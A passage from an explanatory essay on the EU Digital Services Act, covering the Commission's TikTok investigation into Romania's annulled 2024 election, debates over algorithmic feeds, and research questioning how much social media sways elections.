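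In the Romanian case, politicians who want tougher enforcement also complain about secrecy. Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reports that Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission in September 2026 to publish its findings. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) quotes two Romanian members of the Parliament who had already called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy". Without a published account, voters can't check any claim by AUR that the investigation is censorship, or by its opponents that it has failed.

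Another objection is that regulation would make feeds worse. People used Meta's platforms less with chronological feeds, which suggests that many would miss the algorithm if a law abolished it. The DSA doesn't abolish algorithmic ranking, though, and the less divisive rankings in Stray's experiment hardly affected how long people stayed. The departure of political advertising is the clearest case so far of users losing a service because of a European rule, and most of them probably don't miss it.

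### Whether elections are in danger

Some researchers think the threat behind all this effort is exaggerated. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argued that most people see little false or inflammatory content, that exposure is concentrated among a small group who seek it out, and that commentators blame social media for problems with deeper causes. The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020 mostly support their argument.

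The European cases have not refuted this view, because none of them has established, or was designed to establish, that a feed changed an election. A company can break Article 34 by failing to examine a risk that later turns out to be tiny, and a regulator who waited for proof of lost votes would always act after the election. That is a good reason to require companies to investigate risks, but a weaker reason to force changes to ranking, which would affect millions of people and might bring little benefit.

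Sceptics such as Budak and her colleagues still want companies held accountable for heavy exposure among small groups of users. They also want researchers to have more data, especially from countries outside North America and western Europe. They agree with the DSA's supporters on data access, and rules requiring it are also the kind that interfere least with what people may say.

On December 5, 2024, the day before the court annulled Romania's election, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its records on the risks its service posed to elections. Those records may show how much the recommender helped spread Călin Georgescu's videos. If the Commission keeps them confidential, researchers will have to request the same information from TikTok under Article 40.
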